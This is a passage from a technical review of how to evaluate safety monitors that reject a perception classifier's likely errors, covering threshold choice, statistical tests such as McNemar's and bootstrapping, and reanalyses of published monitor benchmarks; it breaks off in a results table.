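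### What keeps monitors from the perfect curve

Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap between a real curve and the perfect one into five parts. First, some inputs are ambiguous, so nobody could predict whether the answer will match the label. Second, the classifier may be too simple for the task. Third, the scores may put answers in the wrong order. Fourth, a small test adds random variation. Fifth, imperfect training or a change in the kind of input adds more error. The parts overlap, and their sum is only an upper limit on the gap, so an evaluator can't tell exactly how much each contributes. But once the classifier is frozen, a better monitor can narrow the gap mainly by putting the answers in a better order.

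Developers often recalibrate scores so that, for example, answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. This helps little because the curve doesn't change if the answers stay in the same order. Some methods group scores into a few bins, which creates ties and can make the curve worse. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100 and found that temperature scaling, the most common adjustment, made the scores better calibrated but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, but the average is a different classifier, so this result does not show what a new monitor could do for the original one.

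In the same study, the gap widened as the researchers corrupted CIFAR-10 images more heavily. A curve from ordinary images is therefore likely to make a monitor look better than it will be in conditions such as fog.

### One system runs at one threshold

An average over all thresholds is useful to researchers who develop scoring methods without knowing where anyone will use them. But a deployed system has one threshold, so the average mostly reflects settings it will never use. Traub and colleagues make the same distinction, and suggest averaging over part of the range when some coverages are irrelevant to an application. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that a method can have a good area because it does well at 50–70% coverage and still be the worse choice at 80%, and reports such a case from one of its experiments.

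Suppose each rejection adds 1 to a monitor's penalty and each error adds 10. On the toy set, monitor A's lowest total penalty is then 9, from accepting one answer, and monitor B's is 6, from accepting four. If each error adds only 2, the lowest totals are 4 for A and 6 for B. Across all thresholds, A is better when an error is between one and four times as bad as a rejection, and B is better above that. Neither area takes this ratio into account, so neither is enough to choose between the monitors.

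The areas also don't show how using a monitor compares with using none, because the classifier alone is a single point on the curve and has no area.

### Matching coverage or residual hazard

When nobody has agreed how serious an error is compared with a rejection, an evaluator can still compare monitors fairly by adjusting their thresholds until they accept the same share of inputs, called coverage. If two monitors for the same classifier have equal coverage, the one that accepts fewer wrong answers must also accept more correct ones. That monitor is better however errors are weighed against rejections, as long as all errors are equally serious. At a fixed coverage, the monitors also rank the same whether the evaluator divides accepted errors by accepted answers or by all inputs. *ShiftGuard* reports error rates at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage, so readers can look up the level closest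 to their own.

The alternative is to fix the residual hazard and compare coverage. If the toy system may accept at most one wrong answer in ten inputs, A can accept eight answers and B five. If it may accept no wrong answers, A can accept one answer and B four. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, similarly limits the error rate among accepted answers and compares how many answers each score can accept within that limit.

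If one of the monitors has no threshold, as with the box monitor, the evaluator can adjust the other to match its coverage.

If a publication gives only verdicts, monitors can still be compared roughly by discarding extra accepted answers at random. Of the two CIFAR-10 monitors of Guerin and colleagues, the first, which used the auto-encoder, accepted 51.2% of the images with a residual hazard of 0.140, and the second accepted 77.2% with a residual hazard of 0.251. Randomly discarding about a third of the second monitor's accepted answers would lower its coverage to 51.2% and its residual hazard to about 0.166 (own calculation). The first monitor is therefore better at that coverage than the second with random discarding. The second might have done better or worse with a stricter threshold instead.

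Matching thresholds on the test data is acceptable for comparing scores because it gives every monitor the same advantage. The resulting scores don't predict how a system will perform in use, where developers have to set the threshold in advance.

### Setting the threshold before deployment

The developer usually scores and sorts a separate set of labelled inputs, calculates the chosen measure at every possible threshold, and keeps the threshold with the best result. If the costs are known, the measure should be the total cost. If errors must stay within a limit, the developer chooses the threshold with the highest coverage that meets it, leaving some margin for chance.

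Jaeger and colleagues tried a method that calculates the safety margin needed to keep the error rate among accepted answers under a limit. It finds the threshold with the highest coverage while keeping the chance of exceeding that limit below a chosen level. They applied it to ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 with a limit of 15%. On ordinary test images, any excess over the limit was negligible. On corrupted images, the guarantee began to fail, first for thresholds with a smaller safety margin. The guarantee assumes that future inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, but safety monitors are largely meant for inputs that differ from those.

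*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* examines how to choose a threshold in that situation. The researchers tested four monitors in 54 setups like those of Guérin and colleagues, each combining a classifier with one of nine threats, such as unknown classes or blurred images. They set the threshold in four ways for each of the resulting 216 cases: using familiar images alone, or adding examples of the tested threat, of the eight other threats, or of all nine.

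Thresholds worked best when they were set using both familiar images and examples of the actual threat. Without those examples, performance fell, which casts doubt on published results that relied on them. Adding examples of the other threats did not make up for the loss, since familiar images alone worked at least as well, provided the researchers used a suitable measure. Even when they had examples of the actual threat, adding the other eight threats made the result worse. In one case examined closely, the other threats spread the scores too widely, because the classifier was right about some images that looked very unusual and wrong about others that looked almost normal.

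The researchers first used the F1 score, which balances recall against rejection precision. In 116 of 864 runs, this led to a threshold that rejected every test input. F1 does not count correct answers that the monitor accepts, so rejecting everything scores well when most of the classifier's answers are wrong. If 80% are wrong, a monitor that rejects every answer has an F1 score of 0.89.

The researchers got better results with the g-mean:

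*g-mean = √(recall × share of correct answers accepted)*

A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero, because it accepts no correct answers. Setting the threshold by g-mean also balanced accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones better than the common rule of accepting 95% of correct answers did. The 95% rule rejected fewer correct answers.

The g-mean doesn't depend on the error rate, so it is a reasonable choice when nobody knows how often the classifier will be wrong. For the same reason, a stricter threshold can score better even if it rejects many correct answers for each extra error it catches. Suppose a classifier gets 20 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and a stricter threshold raises recall from 60% to 70% while lowering the share of correct answers accepted from 90% to 80%. The g-mean rises from 0.73 to 0.75, but the monitor catches only 2 more errors and rejects 98 more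 correct answers. This is worthwhile only if an error is more than 50 times as bad as a rejection.

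## Testing whether the measured difference is real

Every figure so far comes from a limited number of inputs, and another sample would give slightly different counts. In the 1,000-input example, the monitor lowered decision accuracy from 0.90 to 0.87. A statistical test estimates how likely a drop at least this large would be by chance if the monitor made no difference on average.

### Pairing the results

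The classifier and the monitored system process the same inputs, so each input gives a pair of scores. The table shows the scores for decision accuracy, which counts rejecting a wrong answer as a success.

| Answer | Classifier alone | Monitored system | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 1 | 1 | 810 |
| Correct, rejected | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| Wrong, rejected | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Wrong, accepted | 0 | 0 | 40 |

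The 850 accepted answers score the same with and without the monitor, so the whole difference comes from the 150 rejected answers, of which 90 got worse and 60 got better. An evaluator who just wants to know the change in decision accuracy therefore needs to label only the rejected inputs.

### McNemar's test for decision accuracy

Quinn McNemar introduced a test in 1947 that uses only the pairs whose scores differ. If the monitor made no difference on average, each of these pairs would be as likely to get better as to get worse, like the toss of a coin. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

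*statistic = (number worse − number better)² / (number worse + number better)*

In the example, the statistic is (90 − 60)² / 150 = 6.0. Statistical software converts it into a p-value, the chance of a split at least this uneven if the monitor made no difference. Here p is about 0.014, below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the drop is statistically significant.

Every rejection produces a pair that differs, so for decision accuracy the test amounts to checking whether rejection precision differs from one half.

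A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it also shows how large the change might be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to comparing language models, calculates it from the difference in score on each input. With differences of −1, 0 and 1, the formula becomes

*standard error = √[(worse + better) − (worse − better)² / N] / N*

*95% interval = measured change ± 1.96 × standard error*

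In the example, the standard error is 0.0122, and the interval runs from about −0.054 to −0.006. The monitor probably lowers decision accuracy, but the drop could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points.

An evaluator who compares only the two accuracies loses information about which inputs each model got right. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, imagines two models that are right on 99.7% and 99.6% of the same 10,000 inputs. If only the first model is right on 11 inputs and only the second is right on 1, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0039. If those counts are 25 and 15, the p-value is 0.11. A test that treated the results as two separate samples would give about 0.23 in both cases (calculated here).

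Pairing narrows the interval only if the two systems tend to succeed on the same inputs. Miller calls it a "free" gain in precision because two language models tend to find the same questions hard. A monitor that rejects more than about half of the answers can reverse this tendency, because each rejection turns a correct answer into a failure or a wrong one into a success. Ignoring the pairs would then make the interval too narrow.

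McNemar's test also works for accuracy with fallback. The pairs that differ are the rejected inputs on which only one of the classifier and the fallback was right. Suppose the fallback corrects 30 of the 60 wrong answers in the example and gets 45 of the 90 correct ones wrong. Accuracy falls to 0.885, but the statistic is 15² / 75 = 3.0 and p is about 0.08, so the drop could be due to chance.

Delivered accuracy needs no test, because the monitor cannot improve the result on any input. The evaluator can report an interval for the loss, which is 0.072 to 0.108 in the example.

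### Small and large counts

If the test had only 100 inputs, with 9 worse and 6 better, the change would still be −0.03, but the formula for the statistic is an approximation and is less reliable with so few pairs. An exact version of the test calculates the chance that 15 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 9 to 6. The p-value is about 0.61, so such a split is common.

Statisticians disagree about when to use the exact version. Raschka recommends it when the counts are relatively small, and *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) switches to it when fewer than 25 pairs differ. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against ever using it. They calculated how often each version would report a difference that did not exist, across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. A test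 with a 5% threshold should make this error in up to 5% of cases. The exact version made it in only 2.0% on average, and a rate so far below the threshold means that it misses more real differences.

Fagerland and colleagues prefer either the ordinary formula or a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. The ordinary formula's false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The mid-p version's rate never exceeded 5%. For the counts of 9 and 6, mid-p is about 0.45, so the choice makes no practical difference. It can matter in borderline cases, such as a medical trial they reanalysed in which 16 patients got better and 6 got worse. The exact p-value was 0.053 and the mid-p value was 0.035. An evaluator should therefore choose the version before seeing the counts.

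In very large tests, even trivial differences become statistically significant. If a monitor rejected 7,700 correct answers and 7,300 wrong ones out of 100,000, p would be about 0.001, but decision accuracy would have fallen by only 0.004.

### Testing accepted accuracy

McNemar's test requires a score from both systems on every input, so it doesn't suit accepted accuracy. The classifier's 90% is a share of all 1,000 inputs, while the monitored system's 95.3% is a share of the 850 it accepted. The 150 rejected inputs have only the classifier's score. Excluding them from both figures doesn't help, because the two systems give identical answers on the other 850 and the test would have no differences to count.

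The simpler of two ways around this is to compare the error rates among rejected and accepted answers. Accuracy on accepted answers is above the baseline exactly when rejected answers have the higher error rate. In the example, the error rate is 60 / 150 = 40% among rejected answers and 40 / 850 = 4.7% among accepted ones. The two groups contain different inputs, so the usual test for two independent proportions applies. The gap is 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 27 to 43, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

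This shows that the monitor raised accepted accuracy but gives no interval for the gain, which was 5.3 percentage points. For that, the evaluator can resample the inputs, a method known as bootstrapping:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it. Some inputs will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep each input's label, answer and verdict together, and calculate baseline and accepted accuracy from the new sample.
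3. Record the difference, and repeat the process several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

For the example, this should give an interval of roughly 3.9 to 6.7 points, based on a standard large-sample formula. Miller considers resampling unnecessary for a simple average over many inputs, but useful for more complicated measures. These include the area under an error-coverage curve and accepted accuracy, which is more complicated because the number of accepted answers varies from sample to sample.

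The total penalty for errors and rejections is a sum over inputs, so Miller's paired formula applies directly and no resampling is needed. If an error has a penalty of 10 and a rejection has a penalty of 1, rejecting a wrong answer lowers the total by 9 and rejecting a correct answer raises it by 1. The monitor in the example lowers the total penalty by 450, with an interval of about 315 to 585. This reduction is statistically significant, even though the monitor also significantly lowers decision accuracy.

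If nobody has agreed on how bad an error is compared with a rejection, an interval for rejection precision is more useful. In the example it runs from about 32% to 48%, so the monitor breaks even when an error is somewhere between 2.1 and 3.1 times as bad as a rejection, with a point estimate of 2.5.

### When the test finds no errors

A good monitor may accept no wrong answers at all during a test. That doesn't mean its error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent accepted answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which gives a simple rule:

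*if n accepted answers contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence*

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, recommends it for samples larger than 30. If all 850 accepted answers in the example had been correct, the error rate could still be as high as 0.35%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 accepted answers with no errors.

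Here *n* counts only accepted answers, because rejected ones provide no evidence about errors among the accepted ones. The rule also works for smaller groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety. If the 850 answers included only 40 stop signs, the bound for stop signs would be 7.5%. This is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower.

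The same rule limits claims about recall. A monitor that catches all 60 of a classifier's errors could still miss up to 5% of future errors.

The bound fails if the developer chose the threshold because it gave no errors on these inputs. The guide to medical reviews also warns that finding no harm means little unless researchers looked for it thoroughly. For a classifier, a thorough search depends on accurate labels and on test images that include the difficult conditions.

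### Video frames and other related inputs

All these calculations assume the inputs are independent, but successive video frames are nearly identical. If a classifier misreads a sign in one frame, it will probably misread it in the next.

Suppose the 1,000 inputs in the example are frames from 100 video clips, ten from each. The monitor accepts or rejects whole clips, and the classifier is either right or wrong throughout each rejected clip. The 90 rejected correct answers then come from 9 clips, and the 60 rejected wrong answers from 6. This is the same evidence as in the 100-input test, so the exact p-value is 0.61, but a test on individual frames would give 0.014.

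Resampling whole groups fixes this. At each step, the evaluator draws 100 clips instead of 1,000 frames and includes every frame of each clip drawn. In this extreme case, the interval for the change in decision accuracy widens from [−0.054, −0.006] to about [−0.11, +0.05].

Real groups are usually less uniform. Miller gives a formula that adjusts the standard error for how closely results within a group agree, and applies it to tests of language models. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was three times as large as the unadjusted one. On another reading test, it was only 10% larger. An evaluator therefore has to calculate the correction from the data and can't guess it from the size of the groups.

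The groups should be large enough to keep related inputs together. For a car, a group might be a whole drive, and for landing images, all the pictures of one runway. Disturbed copies of a photograph belong with the original, so the 420 images in Guerin and colleagues' drone test formed at most 70 independent groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples questions together with all their rewordings. Even resampling by group is unreliable with only a handful of groups, and the evaluator then needs more clips or runways rather than more frames.

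Grouping also weakens the 3/*n* bound. If 850 error-free frames come from 85 clips, the safe choice for *n* is 85, which raises the bound from 0.35% to 3.5%.

### How many inputs a test needs

An evaluator can estimate the size of the test in advance by choosing the smallest change worth detecting. Miller's formula, applied to decision accuracy, becomes

*inputs needed = 7.85 × (share rejected − change²) / change²*

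The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. Estimating the share rejected beforehand only requires running the monitor on unlabelled inputs. The results in the table are rounded.

| Change to detect | 5% rejected | 15% rejected | 30% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,900 | 11,800 | 23,500 |
| 0.03 | 430 | 1,300 | 2,600 |

The example has a rejection rate of 15% and a change of 0.03, so the test would need about 1,300 inputs to detect the change reliably. With 1,000 inputs, it would have about a 69% chance of detecting a true change of that size. With 100, it could reliably detect only a change of about 0.11 or more.

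Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many inputs. Related inputs increase the number further, because it grows with the square of the standard error. If grouping triples the standard error, the evaluator needs nine times as many inputs. For comparisons that don't fit a simple formula, the evaluator can simulate many tests with assumed error rates and count how often they detect the difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both methods.

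### Several monitors on many test sets

Testing several monitors raises the risk of a false finding. If ten monitors made no real difference and each had an independent 5% chance of appearing significant, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. Holm's procedure corrects for this. With ten comparisons, the evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 / 10, the next with 0.05 / 9 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

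When researchers compare monitors on many test sets, they often use the Friedman test, which Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends. It ranks the monitors on each test set, with 1 for the best, and averages each monitor's ranks. If the monitors were equally good, their average ranks would be similar. For *k* monitors and *D* test sets,

*statistic = 12D / [k(k + 1)] × [sum of squared average ranks − k(k + 1)² / 4]*

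Suppose monitors A, B and C have average ranks of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 over 20 test sets. The statistic is 20 × (12.5 − 12) = 10 and p is about 0.007, so at least one monitor probably differs from another. To find out which, researchers often use Nemenyi's comparisons. Two monitors differ significantly if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

*critical difference = q × √[k(k + 1) / (6D)]*

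The value of *q* comes from a table and is 2.343 for three monitors at the 5% level. The critical difference is then 0.74, so A is significantly better than C, but B does not differ significantly from either.

Ranks can combine results from test sets of very different difficulty, but they ignore the size of each difference. A monitor that is slightly better on most test sets ranks above one that is much better on a few. The test also requires independent test sets, so it is not valid for twenty disturbed versions of one image collection.

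Another flaw in Nemenyi's method is that the result for two monitors depends on which others are in the study. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives an example with two classifiers, each of which wins on 10 of 20 datasets by the same margin. Compared on their own, they show no difference. When three other classifiers are added, Nemenyi's method finds one of the two significantly better. A developer could exploit this by including several weaker versions of a new monitor, which push a rival further down the rankings wherever the new monitor wins.

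Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of methods separately and correcting for the number of comparisons. They suggest the sign test, which counts the test sets each method wins, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for which wins were larger. In both tests, the p-value for two methods does not depend on the other methods in the study.

Making fewer comparisons also helps. Four monitors and the classifier alone form ten pairs, but only four of those pairs include the classifier alone. Demšar compared four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets. He found no significant differences at the 5% level with Nemenyi's method, which compares every pair. When he used Holm's procedure to compare only the three tuned versions with the untuned one, two of them were significantly better. If the aim is to decide whether to use a monitor, the classifier alone should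 be the reference. The measure must then be computable without a monitor, as decision accuracy and the total penalty are.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A test can miss a real difference because it uses too few inputs or because its method is too cautious. In the 100-input example, p was 0.61, but the interval for the change in decision accuracy ran from about −0.11 to +0.05, so the monitor could be doing serious harm or some good.

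Monitor B in the ranking example shows the same problem. It did not differ significantly from A or C, yet it can't be equal to both, because A and C differ from each other. Demšar says the correct conclusion in such a case is that the data are insufficient to place B. Ferreira and colleagues, who used the Friedman and Nemenyi tests in their benchmark, went further and concluded from the lack of a significant difference that no monitor was best.

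To show that two monitors are practically equal, an evaluator has to decide before the test how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If a change of less than 0.01 in decision accuracy is unimportant, an interval from −0.004 to +0.006 supports practical equality and one from −0.03 to +0.03 does not, even though neither shows a statistically significant difference.

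## What published comparisons have found

Published comparisons of classifiers with and without monitors seem to contradict each other. In one, every monitor made the classifier look much worse on ordinary images. In another, a monitor removed all of a classifier's errors and almost none of its correct answers. The studies used different images, classifiers, thresholds and scores, so their headline figures are hardly comparable.

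### Ordinary images

Ferreira and colleagues tested three monitors in their 2021 benchmark, which they believed was the first of its kind. The classifier was LeNet, a small network from the 1990s with about 100,000 adjustable values. One monitor learned to reconstruct images of each class and rejected those it reconstructed badly. The other two were a box monitor and ODIN.

The researchers used their 79 test sets to measure how well the monitors detected OOD images. They compared the classifier with and without a monitor only on ordinary images, using the Matthews coefficient:

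| System | German road signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| With the reconstruction monitor | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| With the box monitor | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| With ODIN | 0.50 | 0.64 |

They conclude that such monitors tend to harm the system by rejecting too many correct answers. However, they do not state how they count a rejected answer in the coefficient, so either interpretation given earlier could be correct.

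If the published figures include "rejected" as an extra class, and the monitors rejected images at random from equally common classes, they would have rejected roughly 38–57% of the road signs and 13–30% of the CIFAR-10 images (own calculation). LeNet classified about 96% of the road signs correctly, so nearly all of the road-sign rejections would have removed correct answers.

If the lower figures instead describe only the accept-or-reject decisions, a monitor that rejected 60% of LeNet's errors on road signs and 2% of its correct answers would have a coefficient of about 0.56. It would raise decision accuracy from 0.960 to 0.965. The published figures could therefore describe either harmful monitors or fairly good ones.

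The thresholds don't show which reading is correct. For the reconstruction monitor, the researchers set the threshold at the average reconstruction error for each class in training. That threshold can easily reject close to half of all ordinary images, which fits the first reading. For ODIN, they used the lowest score among the training images. The monitor should then accept almost every ordinary image, so lost answers can't easily explain a fall from 0.96 to 0.50.

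The published false alarm rates are also too inconsistent to be useful. Every test based on CIFAR-10 included unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so a monitor with fixed settings should reject about the same share of them each time. But the reconstruction monitor's false alarm rate is 0% in the test with rotated images, 42% with heavy snow and 89% with attacked images.

Even if the first reading is right, the result is narrow. Monitors have the most difficulty showing a benefit on ordinary images, because the classifier makes few errors on them. LeNet is also far weaker than later networks, and its internal values may separate right answers from wrong ones less clearly. However, the researchers tried several settings for two of the monitors and reported the best results, which favours the monitors.

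Dario and colleagues published safety gain (SG), residual hazard (RH) and availability cost (AC) for their runway detector, so readers can calculate the other measures. Each of their 2,212 ordinary test images shows one runway. They counted an image as wrong if the model missed the runway or marked something else. The area shared by the predicted and true boxes had to be at least 70% of the area they covered together, rather than the more usual 50%. Some of the errors are therefore runways that the model found but located imprecisely.

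The model was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The researchers also report that it found 78.1% of the runways, which would mean it was wrong on at least 21.9% of the images, so the two figures probably come from different settings. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Images rejected | Rejection precision | Accepted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
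| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | – | 0.798 |
| Flight conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 22% | 0.804 |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 21% | 0.801 |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 38% | 0.819 |
| Flight conditions and input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 21% | 0.805 |
| Flight conditions and box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 27% | 0.824 |
| Input and box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 26% | 0.820 |
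| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 24% | 0.823 |

With all three monitors, accepted accuracy rose from 0.798 to 0.823, but the system rejected 41% of the images. With the box monitor alone, accepted accuracy was 0.819 and the system rejected only 11%. Adding the other two monitors raised accepted accuracy by less than half a percentage point and made the system reject another 30% of the images.

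The reason is that those two monitors hardly separated wrong answers from correct ones. Their precision was 21% and 22%, compared with 20.2% for random rejection. With 2,212 images, neither figure differs significantly from chance (own calculation), even before allowing for pictures of the same runway being similar. The box monitor's 38% is clearly better than chance but still below 50%, so decision accuracy fell from 0.798 to 0.772 with the box monitor and to 0.584 with all three.

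The model was right on 78% of the images that the flight-conditions monitor rejected, almost as often as on the whole test set. Its accuracy on these images gives little reason to reject them, but doing so may still be sensible because the system is not intended for those conditions.

Dario and colleagues observe that the safety gain from combining three monitors is nearly the sum of their separate gains, and take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. The separate gains add up to 0.127, and the combined gain is 0.097. But three monitors that rejected inputs at random, each rejecting the same share of errors as one of the real monitors, would have a combined gain of about 0.102 (own calculation). The gains of any unrelated monitors, even useless ones, nearly add up, so this is weak evidence that the combination is worthwhile.

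Under the penalties from the earlier section, the system does best with no monitor if an error is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a rejection. Between 2.7 and 4.9, the box monitor alone is best, and between 4.9 and 5.7, the box and flight-conditions monitors together are best. Above 5.7, rejecting every image is best. Using all three monitors is never the best option, though it comes within 1% of the best at a ratio of about 5.6.

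Dario and colleagues themselves consider the loss of availability too high for use in safety-critical systems, even with a single monitor.

### Disturbed and unfamiliar images

Monitors should do better when the classifier makes more errors, and some published results on disturbed images look excellent, but at least one of them came from rejecting almost every image. Dario and colleagues tested 15 disturbed versions of the landing images. Under light Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by a small random amount, the input monitor reduced the residual hazard from 0.319 to zero by rejecting 99.8% of the 2,212 images, all but about four. The rejected images that the model had classified correctly made up 67.9% of the full set. In five of the 15 conditions, the monitor rejected every image.

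Rejecting everything raised decision accuracy in the four conditions where the model was usually wrong: strong brightening, strong blur, and medium and strong noise. In the other eleven conditions, the input monitor rejected more correct answers than wrong ones, even though every image in the test was disturbed.

In operation, most images would be ordinary. The input monitor lowers decision accuracy by 0.109 on ordinary images (0.150 − 0.041) and raises it by 0.210 on strongly brightened ones (0.605 − 0.395). If *q* is the share of strongly brightened images and the rest are ordinary, the monitor raises decision accuracy when

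*0.210 × q > 0.109 × (1 − q)*

This is true only if *q* is above 34%, so the monitor would improve decision accuracy only on a route where the camera is badly overexposed more than about a third of the time. Few people would fly such a route. With strong noise instead of brightening, the threshold is 15%. A higher penalty for errors would lower both thresholds.

The box monitor had the opposite problem. It rejected few disturbed images, and under noise it rejected correct answers more often than errors. At the medium noise level, the model was right on 40% of the images. The monitor rejected 6% of the model's errors but 37% of its correct answers, so accuracy on the accepted images fell to 31%. In this case, using no monitor would have been better on every accuracy measure.

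The monitor's design probably explains this. It checks the model's internal values for each runway that the model reports. If noise prevents the model from finding a runway at all, which is its most serious kind of error, the monitor may have nothing to check and so accept the image. When the model does find the runway, noise can push the values outside the box, and the monitor rejects a correct answer. Dario and colleagues recommend running the input monitor first to remove disturbed images, but that avoids the problem only where the input monitor rejects nearly everything.

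For classifiers, monitors of internal values have done much better. Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023), in *SENA*, compared five monitors in 38 tests and scored them on the classifier's errors. SENA, their own monitor, works separately for each class:

1. It records the network's internal values for the training images of that class and keeps those of the most typical correctly classified ones.
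2. It measures how far these lie from each other, and how far they lie from the values for misclassified images.
3. It sets a threshold in the range where the two sets of distances overlap.
4. In operation, it rejects an answer if the new image's average distance from the stored values is above the threshold.

The researchers used a ResNet, which is much deeper than LeNet, for colour images and a smaller network for handwritten digits. The table gives average Matthews coefficients for the accept-or-reject decisions, calculated from the published results. It leaves out two other monitors that use the network's raw class scores.

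| Kind of test | Number of tests | SENA | Box monitor | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 16 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Altered images | 16 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Attacked images | 6 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Every coefficient in the study is positive, so all five monitors raised accepted accuracy in all 38 tests. These results are much better than those in the 2021 benchmark.

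The evidence for SENA itself is weaker. It did as well as the box monitor on new classes and slightly worse on altered images. It did better on attacked images, but only six tests used them. The 38 tests also reuse three collections of ordinary images, so they are not independent.

The comparison may also be unfair to the confidence threshold. For monitors that needed a threshold, the researchers chose the one with the highest Matthews coefficient on the training images. This avoids using test data, but a network makes very few errors on images it was trained on, and its confidence on them is unusually high. Setting the threshold on ordinary images kept out of training would have been just as realistic and might have given a stronger baseline.

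The tests also included many classifier errors for the monitors to catch, including every image from a new class. For the altered images, the researchers chose the strength of each alteration so that the classifier alone had a coefficient between 0.2 and 0.8. With ten equally common classes, this corresponds to an accuracy between 28% and 82%. They reasoned that a monitor is justified only where the classifier performs poorly, which makes sense for comparing monitors. But the results don't show how much SENA would reduce accuracy under normal conditions, and nobody can calculate whether it raised decision accuracy in the tests without the raw counts or the classifier's accuracy.

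### Monitors trained on the classifier's errors

Most of these monitors learn what normal inputs look like and flag anything else. Two recent studies instead trained monitors on examples of right and wrong answers, with very different results.

*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPROUT, a monitor that can be added to any classifier. SPROUT calculates several measures of uncertainty for each of the classifier's answers. Some use the classifier's own scores, one measures how well a separate network can reconstruct the input, and several compare the answer with those of other classifiers. A further model, the adjudicator, combines the measures and accepts or rejects the answer.

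The researchers trained the adjudicator on other tasks, but the rest of the monitor still needs labelled data from the new task. For tables of measurements, such as records of network traffic, they ran nine classifiers on 26 datasets and recorded which answers were wrong, producing more than 13 million examples. They then tested the monitor on five datasets that the adjudicator had not been trained on, and repeated the process with different groups of datasets.

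The best result is close to ideal. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, was wrong on 22.63% of the records in SDN20, a dataset of network attacks. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the answers, including all the wrong ones, so it removed correct answers on only about 0.01% of the records. Delivered accuracy stayed at about 0.774, while accepted accuracy and decision accuracy both rose to practically 1.

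This shows that an almost perfect monitor is possible for some classifiers, but the comparison omits the option of using the classifiers inside the monitor directly. These include XGBoost, which the researchers call notoriously good at this kind of data. Measures that compare the answer with such classifiers account for about 87% of the adjudicator's reliance on its inputs (summed from the published importance scores). If these classifiers are themselves nearly always right on SDN20, the developer could use them to deliver close to 100% correct answers instead of 77%. A fair comparison would therefore include the best classifier inside the monitor, or a vote among all of them, as a baseline alongside logistic regression alone.

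The results for images vary more. AlexNet, an older image network, misclassified 16.7% of the images from Food-101, a collection of food photographs. SPROUT caught about 80% of these errors, reducing the residual hazard to 3.3%. The rejection rate appears only in a chart. SPROUT rejected wrong answers on 13.4% of the images, so it raised decision accuracy only if it rejected correct answers on fewer than 13.4%, for a total rejection rate below 26.8%.

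On CIFAR-10, SPROUT caught almost all errors and rejected fairly few answers. On collections of flower and facial-expression images, it removed only a small share of the errors. In each test, the adjudicator had learned from only the other three image collections. Its training seems to have carried over to some collections but not others, and four collections are too few to tell which kinds of image it suits.

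Khokhar and colleagues argue that turning wrong answers into missing ones is a benefit in itself, because the rest of the system can react to a missing answer. They don't claim that SPROUT delivers more correct answers.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, in contrast, describes a monitor that learns rules linking driving conditions to an object detector's errors, without using other classifiers. The conditions include weather, road type, time of day, brightness and contrast, so an engineer can read the rules and see, for instance, that the detector is unreliable on dark city streets at night. The method uses fuzzy logic, in which an image can partly match a set of conditions.

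The researchers trained the monitor on 6,127 images from a collection of American driving videos and tested it on others. They first excluded conditions they had already found unsuitable, leaving about 2,285 test images. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed an object, and compared the monitor with other ways of learning from the same conditions.

| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | SG + RH |
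|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.396 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 0.475 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.414 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.475 |
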